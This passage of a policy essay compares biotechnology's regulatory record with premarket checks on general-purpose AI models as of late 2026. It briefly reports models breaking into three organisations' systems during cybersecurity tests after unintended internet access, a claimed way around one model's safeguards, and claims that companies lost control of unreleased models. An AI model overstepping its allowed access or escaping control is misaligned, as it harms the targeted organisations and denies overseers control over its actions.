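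The drugs sold before 1962 support this argument. Companies had only needed to show that those drugs were safe, so the FDA later reviewed whether they worked. By 1984 it had examined 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of these for decades. This also casts doubt on Peltzman's finding that the reforms did little to protect patients from ineffective drugs.

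However, the evidence companies are required to produce is not always made public. Hwang and colleagues found that journals had published the main trial results for only 40 percent of the drugs that failed. Another company may then test a similar drug on new patients without knowing that the first one failed.

Governments can also pay for trials themselves. The NIH funded the 1981 propranolol trial and a trial of two drugs that doctors were giving to heart attack survivors to prevent irregular heartbeats. The FDA had approved both drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 the trial showed that patients taking them were more than twice as likely to die as patients taking a placebo. The approval process had produced evidence about the wrong outcome, and a publicly funded trial corrected the mistake. But governments can't afford to test every drug that companies want to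 sell, and for most new drugs only the manufacturer has a reason to pay for a large trial.

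## Biotechnology sold with little or no approval, and other explanations of the record

If FDA approval kept biotechnology's customers safe, products sold without it should have hurt more people. Several such products exist, which allows a rough test of premise 4, the claim that premarket approval explains much of the good record. The law exempted some of these products, and others stayed on sale because the FDA did not enforce the rules.

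### L-tryptophan

L-tryptophan is an amino acid, a building block of protein, and people get enough of it from ordinary food. In the 1980s many Americans also took it as a supplement for insomnia, premenstrual tension or depression. Six Japanese companies made all the bulk powder. The largest, Showa Denko, made it with engineered bacteria.

On 7 November 1989, the FDA learned that people taking L-tryptophan had developed severe muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. It warned the public four days later and asked for a national recall on 17 November. *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990) counted 1,531 cases and 27 deaths by July 1990. In 2001 the FDA put the deaths at 37 or more and thought the true number of cases was much higher. The recall worked well. Archer (1991), an FDA official, told Congress that fewer than 1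 percent of the reported cases began after it.

According to Archer, L-tryptophan supplements needed FDA approval as a food additive, and also as a drug if the seller claimed that they treated an illness. The FDA seized some tablets in 1977 but lost in court, partly because it had mistakenly left L-tryptophan on a published list of safe ingredients. It dropped a second case after five years. Congress had just restricted the FDA's power over vitamins and minerals, and nobody had reported injuries from L-tryptophan, so the agency decided that more lawsuits were not worth the effort.

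Researchers still disagree about what went wrong. *An investigation of the cause of the eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome associated with tryptophan use* (Belongia, Hedberg and colleagues, 1990) traced the supplements that people in Minnesota had taken. One company had made the L-tryptophan taken by 29 of 30 patients and by 21 of 35 people in a comparison group. That company had recently started using a new strain of bacteria and had also reduced the powdered carbon it used to filter out impurities.

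The odds that a batch had received less carbon were nine times as high for batches that patients had taken as for the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.1 to 84.6). The odds that a batch came from the new strain were six times as high (0.8 to 51.8). Both estimates are very uncertain. The company had also made the two changes at nearly the same time, so the study could not separate their effects.

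The FDA was not sure that a contaminant caused the epidemic. It pointed out that many people took Showa Denko's product without falling ill, that similar illnesses had occurred before 1989, and that L-tryptophan without the main suspected contaminant also damaged rat tissue. *Tryptophan produced by Showa Denko and epidemic eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* (1996) attributes the epidemic to the company's product with more confidence, because the products of the other five manufacturers had no clear link to the illness.

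This dispute matters more to whether genetic engineering was dangerous than to whether approval would have helped. If L-tryptophan had been an approved drug, its maker would have had to justify both the new strain and the weaker filtration to the FDA.

The FDA might still have missed the problem. Citeline's *FDA-APPROVED L-TRYPTOPHAN MANUFACTURING PROCEDURES RECOMMENDED* describes a report arguing that Showa Denko's powder met the official purity standard for drug ingredients and that some drug companies had bought it too. Archer's testimony gives this some support. In February 1991 the FDA extended the recall to lawful products containing Showa Denko's L-tryptophan, so approval had not kept the powder out of them.

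Since 1994, supplements have not needed approval. *Detection of impurities in dietary supplements containing l-tryptophan* found more than 800 supplements containing L-tryptophan in an American database of product labels, and no second epidemic has followed. One reason may be that purity standards changed in the mid-1990s and, according to *Analytical Chemistry of Impurities in Amino Acids Used as Nutrients*, now require two suspected contaminants to be undetectable. A published standard can apparently prevent a known harm, but in 1989 nobody knew to look for these contaminants.

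### Engineered foods and StarLink corn

Engineered food is the best example of biotechnology that did well without FDA approval. Under a 1992 policy, the developer of an engineered crop assesses the food's safety and can then consult the FDA voluntarily. FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* explains that the agency reads a summary of the assessment and checks for problems such as a new toxin or allergen. If satisfied, the agency writes that it has no further questions. It says developers routinely take part.

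As the FDA explained it, the policy does require approval for any substance that a company intentionally introduces into food, including through breeding, unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe. But the agency presumed that engineered foods met this exception. Pelletier (2005) objects that nobody knew at the time whether genetic engineering caused more unintended changes than ordinary breeding, and that the FDA could not name a method of screening for unexpected allergens and toxins. CSPI, a consumer group, examined 14 of the 53 summaries that the FDA had reviewed by then and concluded that companies were providing too little data, but it thought that the crops on sale appeared to be safe.

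The main review of the evidence, the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), reached a similar conclusion about safety. It examined animal studies, the chemical composition of the foods, and the health of livestock before and after farmers began using engineered feed. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered foods since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. The review found no pattern in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism or food allergies that pointed to engineered food.

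The review concluded that the evidence did not show these foods to be riskier to health than their conventional counterparts. Comparing whole countries would probably reveal a large increase in a common disease, but it could easily miss a small increase or a reaction that affected only a few people.

StarLink corn produced Cry9C, a bacterial protein that kills insects. Because the protein survived cooking and was hard to digest, both warning signs for an allergen, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the corn in 1998 only for animal feed and industrial uses. Farmers had to sign agreements to keep it out of human food, and they had to treat any corn growing within 660 feet of it as StarLink.

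In September 2000, a coalition of groups opposed to biotechnology found StarLink corn in taco shells sold in Washington, D.C. *StarLink™ Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001) describes the recall of more than 300 corn products. StarLink made up less than half of one percent of the American corn crop, but grain elevators had mixed it with other corn, and the most sensitive test could detect one kernel in 100,000.

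The CDC, the federal public health agency, identified 28 people who seemed to have had allergic reactions after eating corn products. An FDA laboratory tested their blood for antibodies to Cry9C and found no sign of an allergic response to it. The EPA later wrote that no report between 2001 and 2007 had reliably linked an allergic reaction to the protein. So the recall is not evidence that engineered food hurt anyone. But the CDC said the difficulty of the investigation showed the importance of testing for allergies before sale.

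StarLink corn is a poor example of biotechnology sold without premarket review. Taylor and Tick point out in *The StarLink Case* that three federal agencies had overseen it before it went on sale. The EPA had refused to approve it for human food, but nobody managed to enforce the distinction between corn for cattle and corn for people. When regulators approve a product for only one use, the protection depends on controlling what buyers do with it. The EPA has since stopped approving engineered crops for animals alone.

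The National Academies describe another case in which conditions on use seem to have worked. American regulators required farmers who grew insect-killing crops to plant some ordinary crops nearby, so that insects with no resistance would survive and breed with the few resistant ones. They also required the engineered plants to produce a high dose of the toxin. Insects were slow to become resistant where farmers followed this strategy, but resistance appeared where they did not, and in India it became widespread in a major cotton pest. The main harm was to farming, but this comparison is more informative than most because the crops were similar and the rules differed.

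### Laboratory-developed tests and Theranos

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying as a kit. For decades the FDA maintained that these tests were medical devices but usually chose not to enforce the device rules against them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) must certify the laboratory, which can then introduce most new tests without first showing the FDA that they work.

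Theranos, a company in California, used this gap. It said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and in 2013 began offering them in Walgreens pharmacies. Its own machine, the Edison, could run only about a dozen kinds of test, and not reliably. The company secretly ran most of the others on modified commercial machines. After former employees talked to the Wall Street Journal and federal inspectors visited the laboratory, Theranos voided two years of Edison results. One patient later testified that a Theranos test had wrongly indicated a miscarriage.

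The FDA would probably have stopped Theranos from selling most of its tests if it had required approval for each one, because the company lacked the evidence. The FDA did clear one Theranos test, for herpes, in 2015. But Theranos was also a fraud, and a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of deceiving investors. The case shows what a dishonest company could do under these rules, but it is weak evidence about ordinary laboratories, which run huge numbers of useful tests that the FDA has never reviewed.

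The covid-19 pandemic provides better evidence about ordinary laboratories. In early 2020, the FDA required them to apply for emergency authorisation of their covid-19 tests. This slowed testing in February, when the government's own test kits were faulty and the virus was spreading. But the FDA's review also found faults that laboratories had missed. The agency later reported problems with the test's design or validation in 82 of 125 applications from laboratories.

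In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in device regulation for laboratory-developed tests. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025. Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports the court's reasoning that Congress had created a separate system for laboratories in 1988 and put CMS in charge of it. The FDA did not appeal, and in September it restored the old text of its regulations, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion services, had opposed the rule because of its cost to laboratories and its possible effects on innovation and patients.

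The court held that the FDA has no authority to regulate these tests as devices, so the agency cannot simply decide to regulate them if another company like Theranos appears. CLP, a trade magazine for laboratories, understates this change when it describes the result as a return to the FDA's earlier policy of not enforcing its rules.

### Stem cell clinics

Hundreds of American businesses sell injections they describe as stem cells, for conditions ranging from arthritis to autism. Many take fat or bone marrow from the patient, process it and inject it back. Others buy products made from umbilical cords. The FDA exempts some procedures in which a doctor barely alters a patient's own cells, but most of the treatments sold legally need a biologics licence and do not have one.

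The FDA did little to enforce this for years, and the industry grew quickly. Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler counted 570 clinics in 2016, and Turner counted 2,754 in 2021.

Kuriyan and colleagues (2017) described three women with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. All three lost most of their remaining sight after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into both eyes on the same day. The clinic charged each of them $5,000. A careful trial would have treated one eye first, so that a failure would not have harmed both. In 2018, at least 12 people needed hospital treatment for infections after receiving umbilical cord products contaminated with bacteria.

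The Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) found 360 reports of harm from unapproved treatments of this kind between 2004 and 2020, including 20 deaths. Nobody knows how many people the clinics treated, so the rate of injury cannot be calculated from these reports. Many cases probably went unreported, because clinics that deny they need a licence have little reason to report their failures to the FDA.

In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could regulate clinics that process patients' own fat, reversing a lower court. In 2025, however, Florida passed a law allowing doctors to offer some unapproved stem cell treatments, although the treatments are still subject to federal law.

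### DNA synthesis screening

Researchers often order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could use the same service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of the largest suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who their customers are. The group says its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening costs money and can send customers to a less careful competitor, so this form of self-governance demands more of companies than following rules that cost nothing.

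Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with DNA bought this way, but tests of the screening are more informative than the absence of attacks. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. This suggests the screening worked poorly, although the customer was a real biosecurity organisation, so some companies might have filled the order even if they had recognised the sequence.

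Voluntary screening can also improve quickly. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They then worked with the software's makers on a correction that no regulator had ordered, and the corrected tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

The United States has never required all companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The government's guidance, issued in 2010 and revised in 2023, is voluntary. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screened. Like the NIH Guidelines, it covered only those who took federal money. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, but none appeared by the deadline. Members of Congress have introduced bills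 to make screening mandatory, but none had become law by early 2026.

### What the comparison can show

| | Established harm | No established harm |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no effective gate | L-tryptophan, Theranos, stem cell clinics | Engineered foods under voluntary consultation, DNA made to order |
| Gate in force | Natalizumab | Recombinant insulin, StarLink corn |

Three of the five cases without an effective approval requirement ended in harm. This proportion means very little. People remember L-tryptophan and Theranos because they went wrong, while thousands of other supplements and laboratory tests have caused no scandal. The lower row is just as selective, since it includes only a few of the many products that regulators have reviewed.

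The cases also differ in ways unrelated to approval. Governments tend to require approval for products that look dangerous, so a better record for corn than for cancer drugs would not show that approval makes products worse. Similarly, the stem cell clinics may have a bad record partly because injecting cells into an eye is dangerous under any rules.

Comparing similar products under different rules is more useful. The FDA has licensed several cord blood products for patients with blood diseases, and their makers have to satisfy the agency that they control contamination. The makers of the products that infected people in 2018 had not done this. The L-tryptophan case is less favourable to the FDA, because Showa Denko's powder got into lawful products as well as unlawful ones.

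Engineered food shows that biotechnology sold without approval does not always cause harm. But all three harmful cases involved health products, and companies' own incentives have not reliably protected the people who buy them. Premise 4 therefore looks plausible for medicine and weak for food. The DNA companies provide almost no evidence about the premise, because it does not cover deliberate misuse.

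### Whether the dangers were ever large

Henry Miller, who reviewed Lilly's insulin for the FDA, thinks the record is good because the technique was never especially risky. In *Tales of Woe* (2019), he argues that regulation went wrong when the NIH wrote rules that applied to recombinant DNA but not to older ways of altering organisms, such as exposing seeds to radiation. He reasons that recombinant DNA is more precise and so should, if anything, be safer. He adds that in almost half a century nobody has documented harm to human health or an ecosystem from a genetic modification. L-tryptophan is the obvious possible exception, but the evidence about the new strain is too weak to refute his claim.

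In the same paper, Miller blames regulation for preventing useful products. The EPA classified bacteria that protect crops from frost as a pesticide because they displaced bacteria that promote frost damage. Miller compares this to regulating trash can lids as pesticides because they deter raccoons. He also cites a survey that put the average cost of bringing a new engineered crop trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and registration. Miller considers inflated development costs the main reason that nearly all engineered crops are large commodities like corn and soybeans. But regulatory testing and registration made up only about a quarter of the cost in the survey.

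*Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, by Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, counts 4,485 official risk assessments of engineered crops by 2019 and reports that every credible one found the risks no different from those of conventional crops. These assessments are some of the best evidence that regulation is unnecessary, and they exist because regulators required them. That doesn't make the evidence wrong, but no one could have had it in 1975.

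If the dangers were always small, products sold without approval should have been about as safe as similar approved ones, and products that regulators stopped should have turned out harmless. Engineered food fits the first prediction, but medicines do not fit the second, since safety problems have stopped many drugs even in late-stage trials. The antibody TGN1412 nearly killed six volunteers because of what it did in the body, so even a perfectly precise method of making it would not have protected them.

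Miller's argument is therefore compatible with premise 4. Miller objects to adding special rules for a technique to the existing rules for products, and FDA approval of medicines is a rule for products. If Miller is right, the argument reduces the remaining credit for the Asilomar rules more than it reduces the credit for the FDA.

### Liability, reputation and investors

A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. According to Time, Showa Denko paid nearly $2 billion to American victims between 1990 and 1996, or more than a million dollars per reported case. The threat of lawsuits did not prevent the epidemic, perhaps because nobody at the company foresaw the danger. Courts can assign blame only if someone traces the harm to its source, as researchers did with Showa Denko's powder.

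To separate the effects of liability and approval, we need products that have one without the other. Supplements have liability without approval. Childhood vaccines are close to the opposite, because a 1986 law moved most injury claims against their makers into a government compensation programme, while the FDA continued to license the vaccines. Their safety record has been very good since then, which suggests that approval and close monitoring can keep vaccines safe with much less threat of lawsuits. Comparing injury rates before and after such a change in the law, for many products, would give better evidence.

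Concern for reputation affects companies too. Kraft recalled its taco shells four days after the first news report about StarLink, before anyone had shown that the corn could hurt people. Discover reported at the time that the episode might cost farmers and companies more than $1 billion in all. A company that saw this would have good reason to be careful with its next crop.

But customers and investors can punish a company only for what they know about. Theranos raised more than $700 million from investors who could have demanded proof that its machine worked, and Walgreens offered the tests in its shops without getting that proof. Most specialist biotechnology investors stayed away, which counts in favour of expert investors, but Theranos did not need their money.

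A company's reputation may also depend on regulators. The FDA wrote in its 1992 policy that representatives of the food biotechnology industry had asked for "strong but appropriate oversight" to ensure public confidence. Companies would have had less reason to ask if they could have earned that confidence on their own. A good test would be to compare the approved drugs and unapproved supplements sold by the same companies. If concern for reputation is the main reason companies take care, they should take similar care with both, since a scandal in either would damage the company's name. The supplements should have less evidence behind them and more quality problems if approval matters more.

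### Doctors and buyers

Doctors' record gives reason to doubt that they would have kept dangerous products from patients without the FDA, even though most medicines require a prescription. Archer complained that doctors were telling patients to take L-tryptophan, and doctors perform many of the injections at stem cell clinics. Before 1962, doctors prescribed many ineffective drugs, often without good trials to guide them.

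Off-label prescribing can help separate the effect of doctors' judgment from that of approval. A doctor still controls access to the drug, but regulators have approved it only for other uses. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found 19.7 harmful drug reactions per 10,000 person-months for off-label prescriptions, compared with 12.5 for approved uses. But when strong scientific evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was 13.2, about the same as for approved uses.

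The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the result suggests that patients benefit more from the evidence than from the regulator's permission, which is a slightly different claim from premise 4. The FDA's main contribution may be that it makes companies produce evidence doctors can use, and another institution that could do the same might protect patients equally well.

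The stem cell clinics show that many patients will pay for unapproved medicine, at least when they are desperate or the seller sounds scientific. This counts against the remaining explanation, that nobody would buy it anyway. Insurance will not cover the treatment, so clinics usually ask for cash. But insurers often rely on the FDA's decision when they choose what to cover, so their refusal is partly an effect of the approval system.

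Genetic tests are a rare case in which an insurer had to judge the evidence for itself. The FDA did not review most laboratory-developed tests, so a contractor for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, set up a system called MolDX. It assesses the evidence for many genetic tests before Medicare will pay for them in much of the country. If tests that pass this assessment prove as reliable as similar FDA-approved tests, that would be good evidence that a large buyer can replace a regulator. An insurer would still be at a disadvantage with drugs, because companies could withhold the trials that went badly.

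## What must happen before a general-purpose AI model is released, as of December 2026

Most of the biotechnology products that hurt people had got past a safety check that already existed. Premise 5 is that general-purpose AI models face no such check before release. This is still true of American law in December 2026. A company can release a new model without asking any federal agency, unless it offers the model for a purpose that other laws regulate, such as diagnosing disease. But in mid-2026 the government interfered with the release of two leading models, so what a developer can do no longer depends on the law alone.

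### The June executive order

The idea of an FDA for AI had some support inside the Trump administration. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* quotes this remark and argues against it. It also quotes the response from Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who promised that President Trump would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

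The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was much closer to Wiles's position. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

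The FDA also has 30 days to object before a drug's first American trial, but the drug company has to wait during that time, and an objection stops the trial. An AI developer can decline to take part in the government's review, or can release its model before the government has finished testing. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the 30 days are a maximum and that the order gives the government no veto. Even the drug law of 1938 gave the government more power, because it let the FDA refuse an application.

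The order is also narrow because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at helping someone grow a pathogen would not count as a covered model on that basis. Since the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check what threshold the government has set.

AI companies may still find voluntary testing hard to refuse. Tech Times points out that they sell to federal agencies, banks and hospitals, and that taking part could make them more credible with these customers. A similar commercial incentive led biotechnology companies to follow the NIH Guidelines.

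Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the leading companies were about to see a draft. The White House had not published details of how companies would submit models or how officials would test them. In October, as Conner noted, it still had not published the framework.

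### How the government held back Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had decided not to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable was the public version of Mythos. By mid-June, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the administration had imposed export controls on Fable. According to SiliconANGLE, officials feared that foreign adversaries might use it to attack American companies and infrastructure.

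The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so difficult to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Fable returned some weeks later, after private talks between Anthropic and the White House. It had new guardrails that limited what it could do and passed more requests to weaker models.

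The White House also told OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, then its latest model. Because this affected the model before most people could use it, it is a closer parallel to premarket approval than the Fable episode, which was more like a recall.

The June order neither authorised nor prevented the export controls. Its disclaimer about licensing applies only to the section that sets up the voluntary framework, and does not affect the government's powers under other laws. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, also exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review. A company could still argue that a decision was unconstitutional, but it would have trouble getting a court to review the strength of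 the evidence.

Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It argues that nobody outside the government knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. The government gave no public reasons, offered no route of appeal, and had not warned that it might use export controls this way. Cato also dislikes FDA approval and thinks it would be a bad way to govern AI, but says the FDA at least follows an established process, makes decisions on technical grounds and answers to Congress. Cato therefore considers the informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing, and wants Congress to replace it with a law that limits officials' discretion.

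Cato is right about the lack of due process. Its claim that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests is less convincing, because its own account of Fable suggests that taking part did not protect Anthropic. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model, and that they had assured the company it was safe. The government then restricted the model on the basis of verbal evidence, after another private organisation claimed to have found a way around its safeguards. A drug company pays for trials because good results will probably get its product to market, but an AI developer has less reason to take the voluntary tests if its model can pass and still be restricted.

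The administration could fairly reply that it had to act quickly on a new warning, as drug regulators sometimes must. Natalizumab came off the market just as suddenly. But researchers then published a count of the brain infections, and doctors could see why the FDA allowed sales to resume and under what conditions. With Fable, the public can't tell whether the new guardrails fixed a serious danger or needlessly made the product worse.

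House members also requested the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the export controls, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues sent the administration a longer list of questions, including which laws it intends to rely on and which officials make the decisions (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The fact that senators had to ask who makes the decisions is fairly good evidence for Cato's argument.

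### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on the safety of what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

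The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some with a White House task force in early December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

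None of these commitments requires a company to do anything before it releases a model. A company could meet every deadline and still release a model before its auditor had looked at it, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also choose their own auditors and write their own standards. In this respect the accord is less demanding than the NIH Guidelines, which biotechnology companies could ignore but not rewrite.

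The administration defends this approach mainly as keeping the United States ahead in AI. The June order, as published in the Federal Register, attributes American leadership in AI to talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord came out, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

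This argument is about the cost of regulation and does not show that the companies' own rules are good enough. A better defence is that voluntary agreements are quick. The companies are due to hire auditors three months after signing the accord, whereas Congress has been debating mandatory audits since at least July without passing anything.

Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for nearly the opposite. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argued for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It also said that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The signatories include Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, where Emilia Javorsky works.

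If the six companies keep their promises, it will be difficult to know why. They made them a few months after the government forced Fable offline, while senators were negotiating over a power to block releases. Their good conduct in 2027, like that of the biotechnology companies in 1977, would be weak evidence of what they would do without the threat of regulation.

There are also doubts about the independence of the government's own experts. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Independence mattered at the FDA, where Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because the decision belonged to the agency and not to the president's staff.

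### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would give the government a legal power to stop a release. They differ mostly in who would do the testing.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator, which would have to approve each covered model | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December 2026 |
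| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Revised version of a House bill from July 2026 |
| Senate leaders' negotiations | Still in dispute in September | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | No text published by mid-September |

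The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, is the only one of the three named bills that would require government approval before a model is released. Under the other two, a company could release a model unless the government stepped in, which was the rule for new drugs until Congress changed it in 1962.

Hashim and colleagues nonetheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

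The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before a company used a model internally. Some of the danger comes before release. SiliconANGLE reported that several of Anthropic's newest models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding gave them access to the internet. A rule that applied only once a model was on sale would have come too late. Drug law addresses the same problem through the IND.

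Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, one of them a Republican, proposed the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy argues more modestly that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary preparation before a model goes into wide use.

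The main drawback of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version would have required any developer that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model to publish reports about that model. Only companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending, probably about five, would have needed continuous assessment by an independent organisation.

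These organisations would have been private but government-licensed (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block the release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. A judge would then have made the decision that the FDA makes for drugs. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version, had not formally backed the revised one by early December.

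Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are involved in the Senate negotiations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also override state AI laws, whereas none of the three named bills would override stronger state laws.

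Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill in 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers who deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. As the article describes it, developers would have to take part in the testing programme before release, but their models would not have to pass. The testing would produce evidence about a model but would not by itself keep a dangerous one off the market.

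None of these proposals is likely to become law very soon, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills.

### California and New York

The most important state law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of those assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

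A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its own framework, so SB 53 goes beyond self-governance. But the developer decides what goes into the framework, and no official has to read the report before the model comes out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. Even the original version would have left the developer to judge the risk, with the state able to sue afterwards.

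### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act requires much more of general-purpose models than any American law. Its strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations does so. That is a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, reduce any serious risks, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

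The developer does not need the European Commission's approval to put the model on the market. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, a year after the duties. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

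China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Officials test the service themselves and can block its launch by not accepting the filing.

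A published standard requires companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. A company can run these tests in advance and have a fairly good idea of whether it will pass, which Anthropic could not do with Fable.

But the Chinese standard is largely about content, and the first risk it lists is violating "core socialist values". A model could pass by avoiding politically sensitive subjects and still be very useful to a hacker. The rules also exempt models that a company uses internally or does not offer to the public in mainland China. China's system shows that a government can require approval for general-purpose models without stopping companies from producing good ones. It is much weaker evidence that such approval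 prevents catastrophes, because the tests mostly measure other things.

### How these systems compare with drug approval

FDA approval combines required tests with the power to refuse a product. The United States has now used something like that power on AI models, but no federal law lets the government require the tests. The European Union requires tests but cannot veto a model before its release. China requires tests and can refuse a release, though mostly to control what chatbots say.

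Premise 5 is therefore correct about American law, but "no gate" is misleading about American practice, because developers now have to consider whether the White House will object to a release. They have no way to find out in advance what evidence would satisfy the White House, and no way to contest its decision. By contrast, a company that the FDA turns down knows the legal standard it failed to meet and can ask for a hearing, then go to a federal appeals court.

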